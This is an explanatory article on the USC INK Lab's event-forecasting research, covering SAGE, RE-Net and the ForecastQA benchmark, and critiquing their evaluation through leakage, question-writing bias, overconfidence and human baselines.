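# The USC INK Lab, ForecastQA and early language-model event forecasting

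## The INK Lab and its forecasting work before ForecastQA

The Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab is a natural language processing research group at the University of Southern California (USC), led by Xiang Ren. In 2021, members of the lab and colleagues at USC's Information Sciences Institute published ForecastQA, an early test of whether language models can forecast. It is a set of questions about news events that a system has to answer from articles published before the event.

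A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Researchers in that period took a model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned the general patterns of a language, and trained it further on one specific task.

The lab dates from about the start of 2018. Ren joined USC in December 2017, according to IQ.wiki's *Sean Ren*, and the lab's news list begins in April 2018. Ren also leads a research team at the Information Sciences Institute, according to USC ISI's *Xiang Ren*, and the forecasting work came out of that connection.

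The research agenda on the USC INK Lab's home page has two main interests, learning from few labels and using knowledge and reasoning in language. A label is the right answer that a person attaches to a training example. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so the group looked for ways to get more out of each one, for instance by asking people to explain why an answer is right and training the model on the explanation too. Its work on knowledge included tests of common sense such as CommonGen and NumerSense. Forecasting was a sideline for the lab and does not appear by name in its news list. Its main forecasting paper was one of twelve papers it placed at a single conference in 2020.

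That list stops in June 2022, so the home page is not a reliable source on what the group does now. USC NLP, the university's umbrella page for language research groups, includes the lab, but Ren co-founded the company Sahara AI in May 2023 and became its chief executive.

### Research on explanations

A rationale is a set of words from the input, or a written explanation, offered as the reason for a model's answer. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) focuses on rationales that highlight input words. A rationale of this kind is faithful if the highlighted words drove the answer. Deleting those words should lower the model's confidence, and keeping only them should maintain it. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a human reader. UNIREX trains the model together with the component that highlights the words, to make rationales both faithful and plausible.

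A reader can find a rationale convincing and still learn nothing from it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested usefulness directly. Crowd workers answered a question, read a language model's rationale for it, and answered again. Five people took each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. A rationale counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

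On StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, 18% of rationales led people to correct a wrong answer. After reading another 35%, people gave the wrong answer. In the remaining 47% of cases, people were right both before and after reading the rationale, so its contribution is unclear. Excluding those cases, about one rationale in three helped. T5-Large, the most accurate of the three models tested, also had the largest share of rationales that left people wrong, at 44%. A model's accuracy had almost no relation to how useful its rationales were.

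### SAGE and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The lab's forecasting research developed alongside a larger project at the Information Sciences Institute. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and machines forecast better together than people do alone. The institute entered Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events (SAGE), a web platform that Fred Morstatter, Aram Galstyan and colleagues presented in *SAGE* (2019). Morstatter and Galstyan later co-wrote ForecastQA. Another team's entry, MATRICS, took much the same approach, according to *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024).

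*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter et al., 2023) reported the full results. Its co-authors included Ren and Woojeong Jin, the first author of ForecastQA. The trial ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. A typical question asked which of several ranges the price of gasoline in Nairobi would fall into in November 2019.

SAGE recruited 547 non-expert forecasters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts. IARPA's evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a separate platform, without charts or machine predictions. SAGE randomly assigned its forecasters to one of three conditions. The first group saw only historical data, the second also saw a model's prediction, and the third saw both and could adjust the model.

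SAGE's machine forecasts were mostly extrapolations. About 45% of the questions matched a single series of past numbers, such as an interest rate. For these, software found the series, projected it forward with standard statistical methods and converted the projection into a probability for each answer. The best model averaged two textbook techniques and clearly beat a recurrent neural network. BERT played only a minor part in SAGE, measuring how similar two questions were so that the platform could steer people towards questions that suited them.

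To combine the forecasts, SAGE kept the most recent 40% of human forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older of these. It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer justifications with more sources. It then adjusted for overconfidence. In the best-performing version, a machine forecast counted as much as forecasts from eight average people on questions with a data series, and as much as forecasts from four on the rest.

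IARPA scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, where lower is better. The score has two forms, and confusing them makes results look twice as good or bad as they are. One form adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. Someone who always says 50% on a yes-no question is off by 0.5 on both "yes" and "no", and scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The other form counts only one outcome, so the same person scores 0.25. SAGE used the summed form, which runs from 0 to 2, with a variant for questions whose answers have a natural order.

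SAGE's best official method had an error score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the control's best score of 0.3398. Benjamin and colleagues reanalyzed the data to measure how much the machines contributed to that improvement. Applying SAGE's combining rules to the control group's forecasts alone produced 31% of it. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own human forecasters brought the figure to 97%, and mixing in the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%.

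This understates the value of the machine forecasts a little, because many of SAGE's forecasters looked at model predictions before forecasting. The pooled forecasts of those with access to the predictions had Brier scores 6% better than those of people without access, although none of these separate effects was statistically significant. However, the winning SAGE method pooled both groups, about twice as many people as the control had, so some of its lead may come from having more forecasters. The stronger evidence for the machine forecasts is that they helped when human forecasts were scarce. When the researchers deleted human forecasts at random, to imitate a system with too many questions and too few people, the machine forecasts kept accuracy from falling as far.

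More than half the questions had no obvious data series. For some of these, the team tried models that used ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a database of political events coded from news reports. Benjamin and colleagues wrote that the models not based on time series either covered very few questions or were inaccurate.

### RE-Net: forecasting from a record of events

RE-Net was the lab's own attempt to forecast from this kind of event data. Jin, Qu and colleagues posted the paper, *Recurrent Event Network*, in 2019 and published it at a conference the next year. IARPA funded part of the work.

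RE-Net uses a temporal knowledge graph, a set of dated facts each stored as subject, relation, object and time, such as "Barack Obama, visit, India, 25 January 2015". Facts with the same date form that day's graph, in which people, organisations and countries are points and events are labelled arrows between them. RE-Net had to predict events dated after the record ends, whereas most earlier methods filled gaps in the past record.

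It does this by giving every possible event a probability, conditional on the graphs of the preceding days. Writing $G$ for those graphs, and $s$, $r$ and $o$ for subject, relation and object, the probability splits into three factors:

$$p(s, r, o \mid G) = p(s \mid G)\; p(r \mid s, G)\; p(o \mid s, r, G)$$

In the example, the model calculates how likely Obama is to be doing anything on the day, then how likely he is to be making a visit if he is doing something, then how likely the visit is to be to India. Splitting the calculation this way keeps it manageable, since ICEWS18, the 2018 slice of the database, has 23,033 entities and 256 relations, or about 136 billion possible events on any one day. But the method has to assume that events on the same day are independent of one another, given past events.

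RE-Net processes past events with a recurrent encoder, a neural network that goes through a sequence one step at a time and updates a summary at each step. It keeps one summary of the whole graph, one for each subject, and one for each pair of subject and relation. To score candidate objects for "Obama, visit", it joins the current summary for that pair to fixed vectors it has learned for Obama and for visiting, then turns the result into a probability for every entity in the database.

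The neighbourhood aggregator condenses each day's events into a form that the encoder can take in. For a given entity, it merges the vectors of the entities connected to it that day. The simplest version averages these vectors. Jin and colleagues settled on a version that treats different relations differently, to distinguish a threat from a visit, for example, and that also includes the neighbours' neighbours.

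To forecast several days ahead, RE-Net simulates the days in between, because each day's events depend on earlier ones. It samples likely subjects for the next day, keeps the most probable events involving them, and treats the resulting graph as history. Then it updates its summaries and moves on to the following day. In principle, one should repeat this process many times and average the forecasts. Jin and colleagues drew a single sample to save computing time and found that it worked well enough.

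They tested the model by hiding one of the two entities in a real event, as in "Obama, visit, ?, 25 January 2015", and having it rank every entity as a possible answer. The usual measure for such tests is the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the correct answer, averaged over all queries. If the correct answers to three queries rank 1, 2 and 10, the reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.53. Papers normally multiply this by 100. The score depends mostly on how often the correct answer is at or near the top, and it is almost the same whether a wrong guess puts that answer at rank 50 or 500.

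RE-Net scored 42.93 on ICEWS18, ahead of ConvE, the next best method, at 36.85. ConvE ignores dates and treats the training record as a single graph, yet it beat every method that used time except RE-Net. This should have been a warning, because it suggests that much of a method's score on these tests comes from knowing who usually does what to whom.

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of RE-Net to measure how much each contributed. Without the aggregator, the score fell to 33.46, below ConvE's. Without multi-step updating, the model's history stayed frozen at the end of the training data, and the score was 40.05. When the model used the true events of each preceding day instead of generated ones, the score was 44.33. The generated history therefore provided about two thirds of the gain from the real history, which is a good result for a single sample. RE-Net's lead over ConvE shrank as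 the forecasts reached further ahead.

### Later re-evaluations

RE-Net's score of 42.93 now looks less impressive, mainly because of how the field evaluated models at the time. A query can have several true answers, so researchers remove the other true answers from the list before computing the rank of the one being tested. If Obama visited two countries on the same day, for example, a model should not lose marks for ranking one above the other. RE-Net's evaluation, however, removed every answer that was true on any date in the data. *Comparing Apples and Oranges?*, a 2023 paper by Gastinger, Sztyler and colleagues, showed that this can hide mistakes. If the query concerns Obama's visit to India in January 2015 and the model ranks Germany first, the model is wrong, but the mistake doesn't affect its score because Germany is removed on the basis of Obama's 2013 visit. This especially benefits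 models that repeat past events.

Gastinger and colleagues re-ran the leading models under the same rules, excluding only answers that were true on the date in question. RE-Net's score on ICEWS18 dropped to 27.86. The data were the same, so the stricter rule almost certainly accounts for most of the drop. They did not re-run ConvE, so it is unclear how much of RE-Net's original lead over it would remain.

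RE-Net had also been compared unfairly with some later models. Those models received the true events of each test day before predicting the next, while RE-Net had to rely on its own earlier predictions. Access to the true events raised the ICEWS18 score of RE-GCN, a model that can run both ways, from 29.03 to 32.58. RE-Net came second among the four models that Gastinger and colleagues tested without the true events.

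A year later, an overlapping team, Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), built a baseline that involves no learning. Described in *History Repeats Itself*, it ranks an answer by how often and how recently the same fact has occurred. If the footballer Marta played for Los Angeles Sol in 2009, Los Angeles Sol is the top answer for 2010. A small correction covers facts that have never occurred before. Compared with eleven published models, the baseline ranked first on two of five datasets and third on another.

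On ICEWS18, which was not one of those three, the baseline scored 28.7 and the best trained model scored 33.7. Both were given the true events of preceding days, so neither score is comparable to RE-Net's 27.86. Trained models do pick up patterns in political events beyond repetition. Still, half of the ICEWS18 test facts had occurred before, and five points is a small gain from several years of increasingly elaborate architectures.

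The more surprising challenge came from work with language models at USC itself. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) used GPT-NeoX, a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters, without training it on the task. They listed up to a hundred dated facts in the prompt, left the last one unfinished, and read off the model's probabilities for the missing entry. Three of the five authors, Dong-Ho Lee, Jin and Morstatter, had also co-written ForecastQA.

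Without the true history from the test period, GPT-NeoX ranked the correct answer first more often than RE-Net did on three of five datasets. On ICEWS18, GPT-NeoX ranked the correct answer first at most 15.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for RE-Net. Lee and colleagues then replaced every name and relation with an arbitrary number, so that "Superbowl, Champion, St Louis" became a string of digits. This changed performance by only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

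On these datasets, GPT-NeoX got no benefit from the names. One can read this as a success for language models, which evidently pick up patterns in a list without knowing what the list is about. It also counts against the task, because a forecaster who knows what the Super Bowl is, or which governments are on bad terms, ought to have an advantage over one who sees only digits.

Two papers from 2026 have similar findings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TKGB* that on some test queries a model can get the best possible score without learning anything about change over time. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*, Özdemir and three co-authors (2026) tested current models on synthetic data in which the underlying pattern breaks partway through. The models struggled to adapt, especially when the hidden groupings of entities changed.

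### What an event database leaves out

Some of this comes from particular models and scoring rules, and some from the data. An entry in ICEWS records that one government threatened another on a certain day. It omits the terms of the threat, the deadline, the reason for it, and the reporter's view of whether anyone took it seriously. A human forecaster would want all of that before estimating the probability of what happens next. Zhang and colleagues still list the lack of such context among the faults of existing datasets.

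The format also limits which questions can be asked. A model like RE-Net can fill in a blank in "subject, relation, object" using the relations already in the database. It can't handle a question about whether a bill will pass before the summer, or what gasoline will cost in Nairobi, unless somebody has already coded that kind of event. SAGE's human forecasters didn't have this limit, because they could read the question and then read the news.

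News articles contain most of what the coding leaves out, and by 2020 language models could process long passages of them. Jin, Ren, Morstatter, Galstyan and three co-authors built ForecastQA directly from the articles.

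## How ForecastQA turned news articles into forecasting questions

Each ForecastQA question comes with a list of possible answers and a date, which Jin, Khanna and colleagues call the question timestamp in *ForecastQA* (2021). A system has to pick one of the answers, and it can search a large collection of news articles first. It may use only articles published before the timestamp, which makes this a forecasting task.

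In most reading tests for language models at the time, the model had to find the answer in a supplied passage. In ForecastQA, the permitted articles should not contain the answer, because they were published before anyone knew it. Jin and colleagues say on the lab's project page that a system must instead find articles that might turn out to matter, work out how the events in them are connected, and make an educated guess.

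The events had already happened, so the researchers knew all the answers. Testing a forecaster on past events while trying to hide the outcomes is called retrospective evaluation. It gives a score immediately, and researchers can repeat it for every new model. The alternative is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

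Past events can also serve as training material. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note that people can't practise forecasting by estimating how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked in 1980, because they know it collapsed. A model can practise this way if it has never read about the outcome.

This condition is easy to break. ForecastQA's questions all come from articles published in 2019, and Google released BERT in October 2018, so the original BERT's training data could not have included reports of the events. A current model's training data almost certainly does, and the rule about article dates does not prevent the model from using what it learned in training.

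### From article to question

The news collection contains 509,776 English-language articles published by 21 sources between 2015 and 2019, so at least four years of earlier news is available for every question.

Using a fixed collection was a good decision because many later systems searched the web with a date limit, which is prone to leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues limited one search to pages from January to September 2024 and found a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Web pages change without getting a new date, and sidebars and comments add later material. One remedy they suggest is to search only sources with clear and reliable dates, such as news outlets.

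A crowdworker wrote each question from a randomly chosen 2019 article, picking something the article reported and asking about it as if it had not happened yet. The worker also supplied the answer, the supporting sentence from the article and, for multiple-choice questions, the wrong choices. The article is called the question's gold article, and the forecaster never sees it.

*ForecastQA* (2020) initially sets a question's timestamp to the first day of the month in which the gold article appeared. A question written from an article of 20 August 2019 would start with a timestamp of 1 August, so the forecaster could read only articles published by 31 July. This hides the gold article and any earlier August reports of the same event. But it also keeps the forecasts short-range, because the last permitted article is at most about a month older than the gold article.

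One of the paper's examples is about the Japanese cabinet's vote on 2 August 2019 to remove South Korea from a list of countries with simplified export rules. A forecaster given a timestamp of 1 August could not read about the vote but could read the news from July. At the start of that month, Japan had tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays, and had opened a public consultation on removing South Korea from the list.

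This evidence made South Korea by far the most likely country, but not certain, because governments sometimes back down after a consultation. The format handles this sort of question well because the articles contain evidence that favors one answer, and the forecaster still has to judge whether the government will carry out its threat.

### Checking the questions

A question written this way may be impossible to forecast because nothing in earlier news is relevant to it, or it may need no forecasting because the answer was already public. The rule about the first of the month does not fully prevent the second problem. If a company announces a merger on 30 July and a newspaper writes about it on 2 August, the announcement is still among the permitted articles.

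Jin and colleagues therefore had three other crowdworkers check each question. The checkers judged whether someone could make a reasonable guess from earlier events, and whether they could already answer with certainty. This removed 31% of the questions. If the remaining 69% are the 10,392 in the final dataset, workers must have written about 15,000.

Of the final questions, 5,903 have yes-no answers and 4,489 have four choices. The paper's text gives different counts after filtering, 5,704 and 4,513, which total 10,217, or 175 fewer. The difference is too small to affect any result and may be left over from an earlier draft, since the paper went through four versions between May 2020 and June 2021.

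A random guesser would get half of the yes-no questions right and a quarter of the others, or about 39% overall. This is the baseline for accuracy on the whole dataset.

### Whether the split follows dates

Jin and colleagues used 80% of the questions for training, 10% for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 10% for the final test. They don't say how they assigned questions to the three parts. If they didn't split them by date, training questions could reveal the answers to test questions. Zou and colleagues give the example of a training question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus bill, which reveals the answer to a test question about whether Trump will win the 2020 election. They avoided this by putting all questions that resolved after mid-2021 in the test set.

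ForecastQA probably does not split its training and test questions by date. The test questions in the paper's error analysis date from July to October 2019, but if questions were spread evenly over the year, the last tenth would cover only about five weeks. A model could therefore train on a question from October and be tested on one from July. The restriction on articles does not prevent this leak, because the later information comes from the training questions.

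The random split probably makes the test only modestly easier, because workers wrote questions from random articles across hundreds of topics, and few training questions would reveal the answer to a particular test question. But a long-running story such as Brexit could produce dozens of related questions, and splitting those randomly would make them easier than real forecasting.

### Unclear questions and known answers

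Zou and colleagues described ForecastQA's questions as "often nonsensical or ambiguous" in the paper that introduced Autocast, a rival benchmark built from the questions of public forecasting tournaments. One of their examples is "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?"

The worker who wrote this question had just read an article about some organisation and its volunteers, so the question seemed clear. The forecaster doesn't have the article and can't tell which volunteers it refers to. Tournament questions usually come with a paragraph of background and exact rules for deciding the answer, but a ForecastQA question has to make sense in a single sentence.

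Zou and colleagues wrote that a high percentage of the questions had such faults, but they gave no figure and had an interest in showing that their own dataset was better. Their examples are still real, and each got past three checkers.

Two questions printed in *ForecastQA*'s appendix have the opposite problem, because anyone could have answered them with certainty before 2019. They concern the age of the tennis player Roger Federer, whose date of birth is public, and the host of the 2020 Olympics, which the International Olympic Committee awarded to Tokyo in 2013. The check for certainty should have removed both. Perhaps the checkers considered whether the news had reported the answer but not whether an encyclopedia would have it.

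Such questions test memory or arithmetic. A model can answer them with what it learned in its original training, so a higher score on them is not evidence of forecasting ability. Nobody has published a count of these questions in ForecastQA.

### Questions written after the event

Even a clear question with an uncertain answer can hint at the answer if its author already knows what happened. The news mostly covers things that occurred. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. People who write questions from news articles therefore tend to ask about events that took place, including many that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand.

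Hui Dai and colleagues used a language model to generate a dataset of questions from news articles. Paleka and colleagues found that one question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. This is extremely unlikely, but a forecaster who knows how the question was made will say yes, because it would hardly have been written unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they called the judgement subjective.

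They also measured how much such clues can help a model. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on part of a dataset and tested it closed-book, giving it the questions and answer choices but no articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on the four-choice questions from Dai and colleagues, where guessing gets 25%. When Paleka and colleagues generated new questions with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

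Paleka and colleagues did not test ForecastQA. Its workers wrote questions in much the same way, so it probably has some of the same bias, but it must be weaker. ForecastQA's best model, which was from the same family as DeBERTa and could read articles, answered only about 60% of the questions correctly. If the wording had revealed as much about the answers as it did in the dataset from Dai and colleagues, that model should have done much better.

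The four-choice format has a related problem. A forecaster asked which trading partner Japan will drop learns that Japan will drop one, which was the main uncertainty in July 2019. The forecaster then only has to choose among four countries, three of which a worker picked as wrong answers after learning the right one.

Question writers who work from later articles are also likely to miss some reasonable questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in the year. The year before, a forecaster might reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of the shutdown year, and the correct answer would have been zero. But newspapers stop writing about a company that no longer exists, so later articles are unlikely to prompt that question.

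Researchers have since tried to reduce these biases. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and a different group of co-authors generated questions from the news and added variants that changed the place or the people, so that some described things that had not happened. Paleka and colleagues later called this a partial fix because many of the questions were still too specific. In the 2024 project, articles from different dates also sometimes contradicted each other, which produced questions with contradictory answers. ForecastQA takes each answer from a single article, so a mistake in that article could become a mistake in the dataset.

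Writing questions from news articles is still common, but language models now do it instead of the crowdworkers used for ForecastQA. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs its model to write questions with answers of one to three words, and excludes yes-no questions and lists of options. Without listed options, there are no clues from badly chosen wrong answers, but the question itself can still contain clues.

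ForecastQA avoids a flaw in some later datasets, where the fact that a question has been resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 collect old forecasting questions and keep only those with a known answer. One of them, from 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no. ForecastQA's questions typically ask about a particular month in 2019, so either answer could have been confirmed by the time anyone ran the test.

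### What crowdsourcing made possible

Jin and colleagues probably accepted these faults mainly because there were too few questions from experienced forecasters to use instead. The trial of SAGE had used 398 questions. When Zou and colleagues gathered every question they could get from three public tournaments in 2022, they had 6,707, and half had no answer yet. ForecastQA has over 10,000 questions with answers, all from one year of news, and about 8,300 of them were available for training. Models like BERT needed thousands of examples to learn a new task, so a few hundred carefully written questions would have been enough to test them but not to train them.

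Questions from forecasting sites are also a skewed sample of future events. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket's questions lean heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sports, and Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. Random news articles cover a wider range of subjects, but they include many that no one would need a forecast for.

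## What ForecastQA showed about language models and human forecasters

Jin and colleagues trained Google's BERT on about 8,000 of the questions and tested it in two ways. In the closed-book test, BERT could use only what it had learned from its original training and from the training questions. In the other test, it also received ten news articles published before the question's timestamp.

BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, picks the ten articles. It scores each article by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long articles lose some credit. This crude method can miss useful articles that share few words with the question. For the question about which country Japan would drop from its export list, an article on the South Korean court rulings that had soured relations with Japan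 might share little except the word "Japan" and rank low, even if it would help a forecaster.

BERT can take in about 512 words and word fragments at once, which is roughly one news article. The researchers therefore had it encode each article separately as a list of numbers, then combined the ten lists. One version used a recurrent unit, as RE-Net did, to process the articles from oldest to newest. Another took the largest number at each position, so that (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) become (0.7, 0.9). This keeps the strongest signals but ignores the order of the articles. A final layer turned the result into a probability for each answer.

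Stronger models than BERT existed by 2021, but Jin and colleagues kept them out of the main results because the models' training text might contain the outcomes. Facebook built one of them, RoBERTa, in 2019 by retraining BERT's design on much more text. That text included news articles published as late as February 2019, and ForecastQA's questions begin in January of that year, so the concern was reasonable.

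### What the articles added

| Forecaster | Material it could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 37.8% |
| BERT-large | Question and choices only | 57.6% |
| Best BERT model | Ten earlier articles | 60.1% |
| Students, majority vote | The same ten articles | 71.2% |
| Students, majority vote | Google Search with a date limit | 79.4% |

The published abstract of *ForecastQA* gives the best model's accuracy as 61.0%, but the paper's text and results table both give 60.1%, so someone probably swapped two digits.

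Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher with articles, a difference of about 27 of the 1,092 test questions. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The comparison between the models is somewhat more precise because they answered the same questions, but the difference would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 18% of them. That would be a low share for two models that each miss four questions in ten. The articles may have helped a little or not at all.

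The closed-book version achieved nearly nine tenths of the best model's lead over random guessing. Some of this is legitimate, because a forecaster who knows that governments rarely fall in any given month will do better than chance without reading the news, and BERT could have learned regularities like this. But it could also have learned the crowdworkers' habits, such as which events they chose to ask about and what their invented wrong answers looked like. DeBERTa seems to have used similar clues in the news-based questions that Paleka and colleagues tested. ForecastQA's closed-book score alone doesn't show how much BERT relied on knowledge of the world and how much on the crowdworkers' habits.

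The small gain from articles is weak evidence about the value of news, because BM25 may have retrieved the wrong articles or BERT may have failed to use the right ones. The students' score of 71.2% suggests that the ten articles contained useful evidence, but the students never took a closed-book test, so it is unclear how much of their score came from what they already knew.

### Accuracy and probabilities

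Accuracy measures only whether the most probable answer was right, while the Brier score also penalises misplaced confidence. ForecastQA uses the summed form of the Brier score, in which lower is better and someone who always says 50% on yes-no questions scores 0.5. The most accurate model did badly on this measure, scoring 0.537. Closed-book BERT-large was less accurate but had a better Brier score of 0.447.

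A model can be right more often than a coin and still have a worse Brier score than someone who always says 50%. Suppose it is right on a share $c$ of yes-no questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $q$. Its score is then

$$B = 2\left[c(1-q)^2 + (1-c)q^2\right]$$

A model that is right 65% of the time scores 0.455 if it assigns 65% confidence to every answer, and 0.535 if it gives the same answers with 85% confidence. These numbers are close to the two real scores, although real models vary their confidence from question to question. Overconfidence is therefore the most likely reason for the bad score.

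A difference of 0.09 on a test set of roughly 600 yes-no questions is unlikely to be luck. So the evidence that the article-reading model gave worse probabilities is stronger than the evidence that it gave more accurate answers. Articles on the right topic may have made the model more confident even when nothing in them settled the question.

This overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. The standard method is to use the development questions to find how far the model's probabilities need to move towards 50%, then apply the same adjustment to the test questions. The chosen answers don't change, so accuracy stays the same. In the worst case, every probability shrinks to 50% and the score is 0.5. The 0.537 is therefore a poor guide to how much BERT could learn from articles, but anyone using the model's unadjusted probabilities would have scored better by assigning 50% to every answer.

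### Tests of where the models failed

Jin and colleagues also gave BERT-base, a smaller version of the model, each question's gold article, and it got 76.9% right. With only the sentence that supports the answer, it got 84.4%. Neither score measures forecasting, because the text contained the answer.

The tests do show that BERT had trouble reading. Surrounding the crucial sentence with the rest of the article lowered its score by 7.5 points, and in the forecasting task it had to work from ten articles, many of them probably irrelevant. The tests also show that a modest model can answer most of the questions from the source, which is some reassurance about the quality of the dataset. The remaining 15.6% could be due to reading mistakes, wrong labels or the badly worded questions discussed earlier, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

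The 17-point gap between 60.1% and 76.9% does not measure the gain available from better retrieval, because the gold article reports what happened and no search of earlier news could supply that. Some of the questions that make up the gap may also have been unpredictable from anything published at the time.

Adding each article's publication date to the text helped some versions of the model and hurt others. This doesn't show how much dates matter to forecasting, because BERT had no particular skill at working out the time between two dates, and the version with the recurrent unit already received the articles in order. A human forecaster would want the dates, since a threat made last week means more than one made three years ago.

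More training data looked more promising. The researchers trained on increasing amounts of data and extrapolated from the results to an accuracy of 70% with 100,000 training examples, about twelve times as many as they had. Starting from 60%, the model would have to keep gaining nearly 3 points every time the data doubled, but such gains usually level off at some point. A larger dataset written in the same way would also teach a model more about how crowdworkers write questions, which would raise its score without improving its forecasts of anything else. Even the projected 70% is slightly below the students' score with the same articles.

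RoBERTa-large, which Jin and colleagues reported separately, reached 61.3%. It answered about 13 more questions correctly than the best BERT model, a difference well within the margin of error. RoBERTa was hardly any better even though it was much better trained and its training data may have included a few of the answers. The overall score can't show whether this leakage helped. Testing that would require comparing RoBERTa's results on questions from January and February 2019 with its results on later ones, and doing the same for BERT in case the early questions were easier.

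The researchers read 50 of the best model's mistakes. In some cases, BM25 had retrieved irrelevant articles. In others, the articles contained the evidence, but the model still chose the wrong answer. Other mistakes came from a lack of common sense or background knowledge, and a few came from questions about numbers.

This is a useful list of things that go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often each one does. If a cause appears in a third of the 50 sampled errors, its true share could be from about a fifth to nearly a half. The sample also leaves out questions the model got right. BM25 may have fetched irrelevant articles just as often for those, in which case bad retrieval would explain much less than it seems to.

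### The human baseline

The abstract reports that the best model lags behind human performance by about 19 points. The humans were seven computer science graduate students who had not written any of the questions. They answered 150 questions from the test set under two conditions. In one they read the same ten articles as the model, and in the other they could use Google Search, limited to material from before the question timestamp. The researchers took the majority answer to each question.

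The 19-point gap is between students using Google and the model using its ten articles. When the students used the same articles as the model, they scored 71.2%, 11 points above it. This second comparison is a better test of whether people draw more from the evidence than BERT does, because the students using Google also had much better sources and could change their search terms as they learned more. The 19-point gap measures how far the whole system of BM25 and BERT fell short of a person with a search engine.

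Both gaps are rough estimates. With 150 questions, the students' 71.2% has a margin of error of about 7 points. With the error in the model's score included, the students' lead on equal information could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points, so they were very probably better than the model. The 8 points they gained from Google amount to about 12 questions.

The comparison is also between a group's majority vote and a single model's answers. If five people each have a 65% chance of getting a yes-no question right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 76% of the time. People share many of their mistakes, so the students gained less than this from voting. Still, a typical student alone probably scored below 71.2%, and several separately trained copies of BERT could have voted too. A majority vote also gives an answer without a probability, so the comparison covers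 only accuracy and leaves out the measure on which the best model was weakest.

A more serious problem is that the students answered after the events had happened. Jin and colleagues asked them not to use later knowledge, and to skip any question where they couldn't ignore it. The students skipped 28.3% of the questions on average, so if all seven saw every question, each question received about five votes on average.

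Skipping questions helps when people realize they already know the answer, but it does much less about hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been likely all along. A student who vaguely remembered a trade dispute between Japan and South Korea in the summer of 2019 might have seen no reason to skip the question about the export list, and yet found South Korea the obvious choice. Zou and colleagues called the baseline unrealistic because it was retrospective, and it can't stand in for forecasts that people made at the time. This objection applies much less to BERT, whose original training ended before 2019.

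Hindsight would make the human score too high, but inexperience would make it too low, and nothing suggests that the seven students had practised forecasting. Forecasting skill varies a good deal between people, which is why SAGE gave more weight to those with good records. *ForecastBench* (2024), a later test of AI forecasting, has separate human baselines for 500 members of the public and for 39 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on geopolitical questions. The skipped questions were probably about the best-known events, so the remaining votes may have come disproportionately from obscure questions, which could be harder or easier. It isn't possible to say whether these effects cancel out. The baseline shows how well a few educated people could answer the questions in retrospect, and skilled forecasters working in 2019 might have done better or worse.

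### How date-limited search can leak answers

The higher of the students' two scores has another weakness, because it depends on Google hiding everything published after the question timestamp. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they searched for material from before the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded each page from 0 to 4 by how much later information it contained.

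For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major leakage, meaning information that strongly pointed to the answer. For 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo, another search engine, was worse, at 81% and 55%. The grading is imperfect, but two people who checked 134 pages mostly agreed with the model's grades, and when they disagreed, they usually differed by one grade.

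Some of the leaks would be hard for any filter to catch. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which was enough to answer a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

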